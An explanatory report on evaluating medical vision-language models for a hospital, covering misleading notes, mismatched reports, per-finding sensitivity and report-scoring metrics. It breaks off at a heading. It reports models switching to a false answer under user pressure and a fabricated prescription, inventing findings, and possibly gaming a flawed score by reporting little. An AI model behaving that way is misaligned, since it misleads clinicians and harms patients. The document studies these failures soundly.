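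Although the notes raised accuracy overall, they also made many correct diagnoses wrong. The study describes its "degradation rate" as a share of cases, but the published figures are consistent only if it is the negative flip rate, the share of diagnoses correct from the image alone that became wrong with the note. For notes that did not suggest a diagnosis, GPT-4.1's rate was 32.8%. Per 1,000 such patients, the model would diagnose about 235 correctly from the photographs alone. Adding the notes would make 77 of those diagnoses wrong and correct 164 others, for a net gain of 87.

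When notes included a diagnosis suggested by the referring clinician, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose further, from 23.1% to 46.6%, and its negative flip rate was lower, at 23.0%. LLaVA-Med's negative flip rate rose from 56.8% to 70.7%. SkinGPT-4 had the highest negative flip rate, 84.2%, but that is about 16 of only 19 correct diagnoses, too few to estimate reliably how often a note would mislead the model.

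Jiang and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on incomplete or misleading notes. This is plausible, but they did not separate notes that suggested the right diagnosis from notes that suggested a wrong one. Some answers might also have changed if they had simply run the model again. The study is good evidence that real notes help on average and that many new errors occurred despite this improvement, but weaker evidence that wrong suggestions caused those errors.

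### When following the text is sensible

Doctors rely on the patient's history too, and text is often better evidence than a model's reading of an image. The scores in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions* support this defence. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from text alone and 67% from the image alone. If the two kinds of error were independent, the text would be right in this share of disagreements:

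0.83 × 0.33 / (0.83 × 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67) = 71%

Following the text would then be the better policy for ordinary records. A test that plants a false report in every case penalises that policy because it makes errors in the text far more common than they are in practice.

The defence weakens as the model gets better at reading images. If the model were right 90% of the time from the image alone, the text would be right in only 35% of disagreements, and the model should usually follow the image. Some text also deserves little or no weight. A report about another patient is no evidence about this one, and a two-year-old report is poor evidence of whether there is fluid around the lung today. A model that weighed its inputs well would rely less on text when there was reason to doubt it, but the warnings to MedGemma barely changed its answers.

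Even when following the text is reasonable, the model should mention the conflict. A doctor who read that the woman's heart was normal and saw an enlarged one on the radiograph might trust the radiologist, but would probably check that the report was for the right patient. If the model follows the report without mentioning the conflict, nobody has a reason to make that check.

### Failing to notice a contradiction

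Some contradictions between text and image are so obvious that sensible weighting of the two can't explain why a model misses them. In *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) took the histories of 203 patients with bone and joint problems and paired them with images of the wrong body part, such as a knee injury with a shoulder scan. They asked models for a diagnosis and the reasons for it, without warning them about a mismatch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, pointing out 35.0% of the mismatches. Llama-3.2-Vision pointed out 15.3%, GPT-4o 8.8% and Qwen2-VL 1.0%. All four models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a current model would miss such an error.

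A model might detect a mismatch but leave it out of its output because the prompt didn't ask about it. Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter (2026), in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment*, therefore directly asked four small open models whether a chest radiograph supported or contradicted a report, with "inconclusive" as a third option. None answered "contradicts" for any mismatched pair. Qwen2-VL answered "supports" for more than 99% of these pairs. Most of one LLaVA model's answers did not follow the required format.

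The researchers then looked for signs that the models had detected the conflict internally. A simple classifier using the models' internal vectors distinguished matched from mismatched pairs with an AUROC of only about 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. Strengthening that signal inside one model, InternVL2-8B, never made it answer "contradicts". Removing the "inconclusive" option raised the rate of "contradicts" answers to 3.0% at most, compared with 1.3% for correctly matched pairs. These results suggest the models mostly failed to recognise the conflict. However, the researchers did not check whether the models could answer "contradicts" when a mismatch was obvious, so some may have avoided that answer.

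Other models rejected false information at first but later adopted it. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models. Each model answered a question about a scan, then a scripted user disagreed and attached a fabricated prescription stating the opposite answer. In 915 of 3,232 conversations, the model explicitly rejected the document and kept its correct answer, but in 40% of those it later switched to the false one. Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched in 77% of these conversations, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B in 11%. The repeated pressure from the user makes this a harsher test than a wrong report in a file, but the results show that a model can acknowledge the conflict and still give the wrong diagnosis.

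There is less evidence on current models, but it suggests that context can still distort what they report seeing. Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trick-or-Treat*, tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon on 40 chest radiographs, each paired with artificial photographs of a patient. When the photograph did not fit the disease suggested by the radiograph, the models invented important findings in 45% to 57.5% of the photographs, compared with 25% to 37.5% when they saw the same photographs alone. For example, GPT-6 Astra correctly described a birthmark when it saw only the photograph, but called it bruising when it also saw a radiograph that suggested an injury. The study tested conflicts between two images, so its rates do not apply to false written reports.

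Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, include one case with a deliberately misleading patient history. All seven 2026 systems they tested chose the right option, but three misread the image. Although a single multiple-choice case is weak evidence, it shows why the hospital should grade each system's description of the radiograph as well as its diagnosis.

### Conflicts to plant in a local test

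The hospital should start with past patients whose main finding the model identified correctly from the radiograph alone. Otherwise, a failure could simply mean that the model cannot see the finding. Staff then run each case with the correct report and again with a planted conflict. For the breathless woman, the changes could look like this:

| Conflict | Planted text | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
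| Wrong side | Her report, with the fluid moved to the right lung | Places the fluid on the left and mentions the disagreement |
| Wrong patient | A report describing a normal heart and clear lungs | Describes her enlarged heart and fluid, and questions whether the report is hers |
| Outdated report | Her report from two years ago, before the fluid appeared | Describes the fluid as present now and treats the report as old |

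In the wrong-side test, the model needs to list findings as well as diagnoses, because it may rank heart failure first whichever lung the fluid surrounds, but a doctor who drained the wrong side could injure the patient. Staff should also check that the image still has its side marker and that no earlier processing step flipped the image.

To test wrong-patient reports, staff can make some mismatches obvious, by using a report for a patient of a different age and sex, and others subtle. They should also keep the woman's text and attach another patient's radiograph, since either the text or the image can be misfiled. Ordinary software should compare patient numbers before the model runs, but it will not catch a report dictated under the wrong number.

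Each outdated report should appear once with its date and once without. If the model relies less on the report when the date is visible, it is weighing the text at least partly by its reliability. If the date makes no difference, the model's reliance on the report is much harder to defend as a sensible judgement.

For each conflict, staff record whether the model's description of the radiograph became wrong and, separately, whether the model mentioned the disagreement. They can then ask the model in a new conversation whether the report fits the radiograph. A model that detects the mismatch only when asked may need a separate checking step. If it cannot detect the mismatch even when asked, a warning in the prompt is unlikely to help. The test should also include unaltered records, because doctors will soon ignore a model that questions every report.

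Planted errors may be cruder than real ones. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a tool that compares a report with an image classifier's scores for nine findings and flags disagreements. The hospital could use a similar tool to search its archive for real conflicts, and a radiologist could then decide whether the report or the classifier was wrong in each case.

To set a pass mark, the hospital should give some of the same altered records to its own doctors without telling them which are false. If the model repeats the planted errors without comment more often than the doctors do, the hospital should not rely on it to catch mistakes in reports, even when it has the image. The hospital could instead have the model describe the radiograph before it receives any report, so that staff can compare its description with the report's.

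## Measuring how accurately the model reads images

Having the model describe the radiograph before it receives a report is useful only if the description is accurate, and how accurate it must be depends on the use. The hospital might want the model to search the queue of unread radiographs for signs of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and move those patients to the front. A radiologist would still read every image, so a miss would only delay the diagnosis, but staff would soon ignore the alerts if most were wrong. Emergency doctors might instead use the model to rule out a collapsed lung before sending a breathless patient home at night, in which case they could tolerate false alarms but hardly any misses.

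The hospital cannot answer both questions from one overall accuracy figure. It needs the model's sensitivity and specificity for each finding, and has to work out what they mean for patients among whom the finding may be rare. It also needs the same figures for the alternatives to the model, which are its radiologists and a specialised classifier.

### One finding at a time

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five small open models with 6,048 yes-or-no questions about radiographs from ChestX-ray14, a large public collection. The questions covered seven findings, with 432 images that showed each finding and 432 that did not. One model answered "No" to almost every question. The table shows the sensitivity of the other four.

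| Finding | MedGemma-4B (%) | Lingshu-7B (%) | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 94.7 | 63.2 | 48.4 | 1.9 |
| Enlarged heart | 73.8 | 51.2 | 12.3 | 29.2 |
| Fluid around the lung | 78.7 | 70.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Infiltration (hazy shadowing) | 60.4 | 58.6 | 64.1 | 40.0 |
| Mass | 46.1 | 61.6 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Nodule | 43.3 | 53.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Collapsed lung | 37.7 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

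MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, 69.8% against Lingshu's 62.0%, but it found only 163 of the 432 collapsed lungs, while Lingshu found 290. MedGemma's 94.7% score for atelectasis is less impressive than it looks, because it also reported atelectasis in 68% of the images without it.

HuatuoGPT and Qwen answered "No" to all 864 questions about a collapsed lung. Their explanations were fluent, and often described the sign of a collapsed lung before denying that it was there. Kale and Bajwa tried four different prompts with Qwen, but it still found no collapsed lungs. At full image resolution, neither model found any of 100 collapsed lungs. A version of Qwen ten times larger found 19 of 432. Yet a simple classifier trained on the models' internal vectors could partly recover the finding, so some of the information reached the language model but wasn't reflected in its answer.

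### A thousand radiographs, ten collapsed lungs

Some of the ChestX-ray14 patients already had a chest drain, which a model might recognise instead of the collapsed lung. Kale and Bajwa therefore ran a second test on 864 radiographs from SIIM-ACR, a collection in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung. MedGemma detected 47.0% of the collapsed lungs and raised false alarms on 4.9% of the images without one. Lingshu detected 86.1% and raised false alarms on 25.0%.

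Half of those test images showed a collapsed lung. Suppose that the hospital runs the models on 1,000 radiographs of which 1%, or 10, show one. For MedGemma, the expected numbers are:

true alarms = 10 × 0.470 = 4.7

false alarms = 990 × 0.049 = 48.5

missed cases = 10 − 4.7 = 5.3

| Model | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Share of alarms that are true | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
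| Lingshu-7B | 8.6 | 247.5 | 1.4 | 3.4% | 75% |
| MedGemma-4B | 4.7 | 48.5 | 5.3 | 8.8% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 | 0 | 10 | no alarms | 99% |

The most accurate model finds nothing, and the least accurate finds the most cases.

The share of alarms that are true is called the positive predictive value. With prevalence p, the share of patients who have the finding, it is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × p′], where p′ = 1 − p

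In the test set, where half of the radiographs showed a collapsed lung, 91% of MedGemma's alarms were true. At a prevalence of 1%, 9% would be true with the same error rates. If the hospital took 100 such radiographs a day, staff would see about five false alarms a day and one true alarm every two days. For half of the alarms to be true at that prevalence, a model that detects 90% of collapsed lungs would need a specificity of 99.1%.

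MedGemma's negative answers do not help much either. A "No" lowers the chance of a collapsed lung from 1% to about 0.6%, which is too small a drop to justify sending a breathless patient home. A "No" from Lingshu lowers it to about 0.2%, but Lingshu also gives a false alarm for a quarter of the patients.

These calculations assume that the error rates will be the same for new patients. They may differ, because MedGemma found 39.6% of the smallest third of collapsed lungs and 54.9% of the largest third. It would probably miss a larger share at a hospital that sees mostly small collapses.

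### Lung nodules, collapsed lungs and bone lesions

Other studies of single findings have also produced low scores, mostly with older or smaller models. Researchers at Kobe University gave six models 247 chest radiographs, 154 of which showed a nodule confirmed by CT, according to AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*. CheXpert Plus found one of the nodules, a sensitivity of 0.6%. LLaVA-Rad had the highest sensitivity, 27.3%, but the lowest specificity, 71%. The other models' sensitivities were 11% for RadVLM, 7.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, 6.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 5.2% for MedGemma-4B.

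The researchers had asked for a concise report, without mentioning nodules. When Kale and Bajwa named nodules in the question, MedGemma-4B's sensitivity for them was 43.3%. The images also differed, but the wording of the request probably explains much of the gap. The hospital's system will have to find nodules without being told to look for them, so the lower figure may be the better guide to how this model would perform there.

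*Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026) tested how well GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet detect collapsed lungs in 10,675 radiographs, 22.3% of which showed one. Specificity was above 90%, but sensitivity ranged from 16% to 36%, depending on the model and the size of the collapse. Gemini 2 Pro had the best accuracy at 79%, only slightly above the 78% that answering "absent" every time would have scored.

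The paper suggests that such models could help confirm a collapsed lung because they raise few false alarms, but their usefulness for this depends on how common the condition is among the patients tested. With a sensitivity of 36% and a specificity of 95%, about two-thirds of alarms would be correct in the study's collection, but only 7% would be in a group where 1% of patients have a collapsed lung.

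Newer models can err in the opposite direction. *Performance of multimodal large language models for the detection and characterization* (2026) covers 3,646 bone radiographs, half of them with a tumour. The models received each patient's age and sex and were tested on detecting lesions and classifying them as benign or malignant.

| Model | Sensitivity, any lesion (%) | Specificity (%) | Malignant tumours called malignant (%) |
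|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.9 | 91.6 | 28.9 |
| MedGemma 4B | 82.3 | 53.3 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 62.0 | 53.3 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 20.1 | 71.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 3.8 | 85.1 |

Claude reported a lesion in 96% of the normal radiographs. Its F1 score was 0.670, close to MedGemma's 0.718, because answering "Yes" every time would have scored 0.665 on this set. A vendor that quotes only an F1 score could therefore hide that its model is useless for this purpose. GPT-5.2 had the best balance, but it recognised only about 66 of the 228 malignant tumours as malignant.

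### Comparing the model with a specialised classifier

The models in these studies all have successors. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, directly compared two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a specialised classifier on skin lesions. The two models received a close-up photograph and a magnified image of each of 200 lesions, all diagnosed by biopsy. They received no patient history and chose from six diagnoses.

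The classifier was Inception v3, an image-recognition network that Google published in 2015. Lynch, a dermatologist, fine-tuned it for about twenty minutes on 68,011 skin images, after removing all images of the test lesions or of the patients who had them.

| Diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra correct | Claude Fable 5.1 correct | Inception v3 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
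| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (precancerous) | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (harmless) | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All | 200 | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

The network's overall lead of 20 points (95% range roughly 10 to 30) is too large to be due to chance. The melanoma results cover too few lesions to rank the three systems. The network also had an advantage because its training images came from the archive of the organisation that released the test set. A hospital could gain a similar advantage by fine-tuning a classifier on its own images, but the network's 20-point lead may not hold on photographs taken elsewhere.

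Naming the wrong disease is not always dangerous. GPT-6 Astra called 14 of the 30 melanomas basal cell carcinoma, another cancer that needs treatment, so those patients would still have been followed up. It mistook at most eight melanomas for something harmless. The network called 14 melanomas moles or seborrhoeic keratoses, and a clinic that acted on the name alone would have sent those patients home. Lynch asked separately whether each lesion was safe to discharge, and a clinic that wants to use a model for that decision should test the model on that question.

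A specialised classifier also has an adjustable threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm. Staff can set it low to rule a disease out or high to avoid false alarms. *CARE-X* (2026) lists the lack of this control as a weakness of models that answer in text. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (2026) illustrates the problem. Qwen3.8-27B answered "Yes" to 88% of questions about 18 findings on CT scans, although the average finding was present in only 17% of cases. Its accuracy was 27.7%. Clef, a model of similar size, answered "Yes" to 19% and scored 77.8%, still below the 83% that always answering "No" would score.

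If the hospital can see the probabilities that a model assigns to "Yes" and "No", it can turn them into a score and set its own threshold. MedGemma-4B's score for a collapsed lung had an AUROC of 0.795 on ChestX-ray14. The 2026 pneumothorax study cites 0.91 to 0.98 for specialised networks at outside hospitals. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the images were different.

For a fair local comparison, staff should set the classifier's threshold so that its specificity matches the vision-language model's, then compare their sensitivities on the same images. Otherwise, one system may appear better at detecting disease only because it flags more images.

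### Radiologists and models on hard cases

Comparisons with radiologists often use cases chosen for their difficulty. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) uses 50 such cases (13 radiographs, 24 CT images and 13 MRI images). Two radiologists selected complex cases with a single clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. Readers named one diagnosis per case, earning a full point for an exact answer and half a point for a partly correct one.

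Four radiologists and four trainees took the test. In August 2025, the researchers ran five models three times each through the models' public websites, and published the results that September. In November, they tested Gemini 3 Pro on the same cases and reported the results in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025).

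| Reader | Tested | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 2025 | 83 |
| Trainees | 2025 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29 |
| OpenAI o3 | August 2025 | 23 |
| Grok-4 | August 2025 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, website | November 2025 | 51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, API, mean of three runs | November 2025 | 57 |

Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high barely changed its API score, from 25% to 26%, but increased its average response time from 10 to 66 seconds. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, scored 52% to 60% in its three API runs. Its website score beat the trainees' by only three points out of 50, which could be due to chance, but its improvement over GPT-5's 30% is much harder to attribute to chance.

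The strongest models of autumn 2026 are probably better still, but the evidence is patchy. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that radiologists remained ahead of all 16 models on the 200 cases of the exam's second version, which also scores confidence. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could tell if two brain scans lined up. On pairs of MRI scans, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 76.3% and MedGemma 1.5 4B scored 50%, the same as guessing. That task is a quality check, not a diagnosis, and a high score on one visual task is a poor guide to performance on another. GPT-6 Astra scored 42% on skin lesions.

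### What hard cases imply for routine work

GPT-5 scored 30% on a test that left out easy cases, a bias that Datta and colleagues describe as deliberate, so the score does not mean that it would misread 70% of an emergency department's radiographs. The 76-year-old woman's enlarged heart and pleural fluid are common findings, unlikely to qualify for such a test. The models also had no patient history, which the hospital's system would have.

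A high score would not show that a model is safe for routine use either. Every case involved a disease, so the exam does not measure false alarms on normal images, which make up much of a radiologist's work. For each case, someone had already picked out the one image that showed the disease. Fewer than ten cases concerned the heart or lungs.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 5% of the hospital's patients are as difficult to diagnose as those in the exam, and that the model scores 51% on them and the radiologists 83%. Using the model instead of radiologists would add 1.6 wrong diagnoses per 100 patients (0.05 × 32). If the model is also 5 points less accurate on the other 95%, that would add almost 5 more. Most of the harm would then come from ordinary cases, which the exam does not cover. The exam's results are better used to track progress between models, and as a reason to keep a radiologist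 for rare or subtle disease.

### Disagreement among radiologists

The reference standard limits how well any radiologist or model can score. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, used 500 CheXpert radiographs that five radiologists had each labelled for nine findings. They treated the majority label as correct and scored three other radiologists and several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, against it.

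Their argument starts with a simple model. If a share q of radiologists would give the majority label for an image, another radiologist drawn from the same group will match it with probability q:

expected accuracy = q

When all five radiologists agreed, the three others matched them 95% of the time. When the five split three to two, the formula predicts 60%, and the others matched the majority 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

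Disputed images can therefore make a weak model look like an expert. Suppose radiologists score 95% on clear images and a model scores 75%, while both score 63% on disputed ones. If half of the test images are disputed, the averages are 79% and 69%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points on clear images to 10 overall. Elangovan and colleagues found this pattern for support devices such as tubes. On images with unanimous labels, the radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. On images with a three-to-two split, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, slightly below the models' average of about 0.76.

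Anyone who claims that a model matches radiologists should report separate results for the images on which the reference panel agreed. The test should also include disputed images, because real patients have them, but they provide little evidence of whether the model or the radiologists read images more accurately.

### Other hospitals and other patients

Error rates also vary between hospitals. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, ran MedGemma 4B, CheXagent 8B and LLaVA-Med 7B on radiographs from a US research hospital, a Spanish regional hospital and the MIMIC-CXR collection. For MedGemma and CheXagent, they compared the error rates for six findings between each pair of collections. The false-positive rate differed significantly in 23 of the 36 comparisons, and the false-negative rate in 24.

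The two models agreed on only about a third of the significant differences, so the hospital cannot assume that a new model will change in the same way as an earlier one. Some of the differences may come from the labels, which different software had extracted from English and Spanish reports. Prevalence also differed, ranging from 19% to 97% depending on the finding among the MIMIC-CXR images with definite labels, while no finding exceeded 10% in the other two collections. Yu and colleagues conclude that each site has to measure agreement again, separately for each way of asking the question.

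Kale and Bajwa note that earlier audits of chest radiograph models reported performance gaps between demographic groups, but that such gaps can arise because the groups have different diseases. For example, MedGemma-4B detected 73.8% of enlarged hearts and 37.7% of collapsed lungs. Suppose these rates are the same for everyone. If 90% of the abnormal findings in older women are enlarged hearts and 10% are collapsed lungs, the model detects 70% of their abnormalities. If the split in young men is even, it detects 56% of theirs. The young men are still worse off, but the remedy is to improve the detection of collapsed lungs in all patients.

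Staff should compare groups one finding at a time to separate the two explanations. Kale and Bajwa built their test set this way, with equal numbers of images for each combination of sex, age band, finding and correct answer. They had to drop pneumonia because the collection contained only five cases in men aged 80 or over, an age at which pneumonia is a serious concern. A hospital will face the same shortage, because it needs about 135 patients with the finding in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 65%.

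### Whether medical fine-tuning helps

Medical fine-tuning can make a large difference to how well a model reads images, but it does not guarantee one, though a vendor may present it as evidence that a model reads images well. Kale and Bajwa's results cover Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two medical versions of it, Lingshu and HuatuoGPT. Lingshu found 67% of the 432 collapsed lungs in ChestX-ray14, while HuatuoGPT and the original model found none.

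*Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) compared two general models with their medical counterparts on four tasks, using 100 images per task and 12 ways of prompting the models. For brain tumours on MRI, fine-tuning raised the average F1 score from 70 for Gemma to 83 for MedGemma, but LLaVA-Med scored 25, compared with 66 for LLaVA. On microscope images of breast cancer, MedGemma scored 38, lower than Gemma.

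The wording of the question affected accuracy as much as the training did. Swapping the order of the answer options "Pneumonia" and "No pneumonia" raised MedGemma's accuracy on chest radiographs from 56% to 75%. A comparison that uses a single prompt could therefore favour either model. These models have only 4 to 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuning a stronger one might give more consistent gains. In the bone study, the general-purpose GPT-5.2 was more accurate than MedGemma 4B, though it is presumably far larger.

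### Running the accuracy test locally

A random sample of the hospital's radiographs contains too few cases of a rare finding to measure sensitivity precisely. If 1% of radiographs show a collapsed lung, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten cases, and if the model finds eight of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 49% to 94%. Staff can instead collect 200 past radiographs with a confirmed collapsed lung, taken consecutively so that small ones are included. If the model finds 80% of these, the range narrows to about 74% to 86%. Staff can measure specificity on 1,000 consecutive radiographs without the finding, then combine both measurements with the hospital's own prevalence to calculate how many of the model's alarms will be true.

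The model should receive the full-resolution images and the prompt that the pipeline will use. The specialised classifier and several of the hospital's doctors should read the same images without the reports. These doctors should be the emergency doctors who now read the radiographs alone if the model is meant for overnight use, and the radiologists if it is meant to replace the report.

As in the text-only comparison, the hospital should set its limits in advance. For the overnight use, it could require the lower end of the model's sensitivity range to be at least as high as the emergency doctors' sensitivity. For the queue alert, it could ask staff how many false alarms a day they would accept and calculate the specificity needed to stay within that number. At 100 radiographs a day, a limit of two false alarms would require a specificity of about 98%, which MedGemma-4B, at 95.1%, would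 not meet.

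## Counting invented and missed findings in written reports

A yes-or-no test names the finding to look for, whereas a written report leaves the model to select which findings to mention. The report can name a real finding but put it on the wrong side, understate it or wrongly describe it as having grown. The hospital also has to count these errors if it wants the model to describe each radiograph before suggesting diagnoses.

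### Marking one report by hand

Suppose two radiologists re-read the 76-year-old woman's radiograph for the test. They agree on a markedly enlarged heart, a small amount of fluid around the left lung, and a healed rib fracture that the original report left out. They see no pneumonia and no collapsed lung. The model, which received no earlier image, writes this:

> The heart is mildly enlarged. There is a small amount of fluid around the right lung, and it has increased since the previous radiograph. There is pneumonia at the base of the right lung. There is no collapsed lung.

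The radiologists split the report into statements that can each be right or wrong, and compare each statement with their own reading. Then they look for findings missing from the report. They rate each error by the harm it could do: 1 if it is unlikely to change the patient's care, 2 if it could lead to an unnecessary test, and 3 if it could lead to the wrong treatment.

| Model's statement | Radiologists' reading | Error | Harm |
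|---|---|---|---|
| Heart mildly enlarged | Markedly enlarged | Wrong severity | 1 |
| Fluid around the right lung | Fluid around the left lung | Wrong side | 3 |
| Fluid has increased | No earlier image supplied | Invented comparison | 2 |
| Pneumonia in the right lung | No pneumonia | Invented finding | 3 |
| No collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | None | 0 |
| Not mentioned | Healed rib fracture | Omission | 1 |

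The report has five errors with a total harm score of 10. Three harmless slips would add as much to that total as one invented pneumonia, so the hospital should also count the errors rated 3 separately. Mall and colleagues object to single scores for a similar reason. They propose rating six aspects of a report, including missed findings, invented findings and possible harm, with weights that each hospital can adjust.

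The radiologists need to agree on counting rules before they start. For example, if a report places fluid on the right when it is on the left, they could count this as one error, or as an invented finding on the right and an omission on the left.

### Automatic scores that compare two reports

Counting by hand takes too long for thousands of reports, so researchers use software that compares the model's report with one written by a radiologist. The oldest scores measure word overlap. BLEU counts short runs of words that the two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, even with other words in between:

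ROUGE-L = 2 × words in the shared series / total words in both texts

Word overlap can score a dangerous error higher than a correct paraphrase. The score here is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both sentences. The original sentence, "There is a small amount of fluid around the left lung", has 11 words. The model's version replaces "left" with "right", so it shares ten words and scores 20/22, or 0.91. "Small left pleural effusion" is a correct paraphrase but shares only two words with the original, so it scores 4/15, or 0.27.

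Label extraction compares findings rather than wording. CheXbert, a small language model, marks 14 fixed categories in each report as present, absent, uncertain or unmentioned. Testers then compare the labels from the model's report with those from a reference report. If the reference for the woman is the two radiologists' new reading, the enlarged heart and the fluid match, the pneumonia is a false positive and the fracture is a miss, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. The score doesn't reflect the wrong side, the wrong severity or the invented comparison. It also gives the invented pneumonia and the missed healed fracture equal weight.

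Entity matching keeps more of the detail. RadGraph extracts body parts and observations from each report, along with the links between them, such as which lung the fluid surrounds. It can detect when a report names the wrong side, but only as one mismatch among many matches. It can also fail to match different terms that mean the same thing. Mall and colleagues added a dictionary of synonyms and a check for contradictions to a later version of RadGraph to deal with this.

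GREEN uses a language model to compare the reports and count errors by type, much as the radiologists did above:

GREEN = matching findings / (matching findings + clinically significant errors)

If GREEN counted the enlarged heart and the absence of a collapsed lung as matches, and the wrong side, the invented comparison and the pneumonia as significant errors, the woman's report would score 2/(2 + 3), or 0.40. The result depends on which errors the language model classes as significant. Another weakness, shared with all the scores above, is that GREEN treats the reference report as complete. If testers used the woman's original report as the reference instead of the new reading, none of these scores would count the healed fracture as a missed finding, because the original left it out too.

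### Scoring a report without a radiologist's version

*RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) scores the model's report by comparing it with the image instead of a radiologist's report, so a hospital could calculate the score as soon as the model finishes writing.

For each of 69 findings, MedGemma 27B answers two opposite questions, such as "Is there fluid?" and "Is the chest free of fluid?" RadRef combines the probabilities of "Yes" into a belief that the finding is present:

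belief = (probability of "present" + 1 − probability of "free of it") / 2

If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the belief is 0.85. A model that tends to answer "Yes" to every question might give 0.9 both times, and the belief would then be 0.5, which favors neither answer. A second model, RadVLM-7B, writes five free-text descriptions of the image. If the share of descriptions that mention the finding is higher than the belief, RadRef uses that share instead.

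Another language model then classifies each finding as asserted, denied or unmentioned in the report. An assertion scores the belief minus 0.75, a denial scores 0.25 minus the belief, and an omission scores 0. With a belief of 0.85, reporting the fluid scores 0.10 and denying it scores −0.60. RadRef gives more weight to findings relevant to the reason for the examination and to more certain beliefs. It then divides the total by the highest possible score for that radiograph.

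In one real case, the radiologist reported fluid around the lung, which had a belief of 0.80. MAIRA-2, a model that writes chest radiograph reports, left out the fluid and instead reported a widening of the central chest, which had a belief of 0.36. The radiologist's report scored 0.20, and MAIRA-2's scored 0.04.

RadRef ignores side, severity and change over time, so it would miss three of the five errors in the woman's report. It also relies on models that have the weaknesses being tested. RadVLM found only 11% of the CT-confirmed lung nodules in the study described earlier, so its descriptions will rarely support a correct report of a nodule. A hospital that used RadRef to evaluate MedGemma would also be checking one version of MedGemma against another, and the two might share errors.

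### How well the scores agree with radiologists

Scores for written reports are usually checked against ReXVal, a set of 50 radiographs with four candidate reports each, in which six radiologists counted the errors. Schwartz and colleagues took pairs of reports on the same radiograph and recorded how often each score was better for the report with fewer errors, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

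| Score | Method | Invented findings (%) | Omissions (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | Word overlap | 42.2 | 49.1 | 45.1 |
| ROUGE-L | Word overlap | 46.1 | 51.9 | 50.2 |
| CheXbert F1 | Labels | 56.2 | 63.6 | 59.3 |
| RadGraph F1 | Entities | 67.2 | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| GREEN | Language model | 71.4 | 68.5 | 73.9 |
| CRIMSON | Language model | 77.7 | 68.7 | 76.9 |
| RadRef | Image | 69.8 | 70.2 | 73.1 |

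Word overlap did no better than guessing. The percentages exclude ties, where a score gave both members of a pair the same value, and RadRef gave different values in only 61.8% of pairs. Counting each tie as half right lowers RadRef's overall agreement to 64.3%.

The ReXVal candidates are real reports on other patients, chosen because they scored well on an automatic measure, so their errors may differ from those in model-written reports. Schwartz and colleagues therefore asked two radiologists to count errors in 100 reports written by MAIRA-2 and LLaVA-Rad. On invented findings, CRIMSON agreed with each radiologist about 76% of the time. The radiologists agreed with each other 57.5% or 71.0% of the time, depending on which radiologist's ties were excluded. On missed findings, no score agreed with the second radiologist clearly more often than guessing would.

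In another test, they compared MAIRA-2's reports with an empty report, with no findings. The empty report scored better on between 1.0% and 90.7% of radiographs, depending on the score used. A developer who trained a model to maximise the wrong score could end up with one that reports very little.

A good automatic score can help a hospital choose which reports to check for inventions, but radiologists still have to count the omissions.

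### HalluCXR: six models on 856 radiographs

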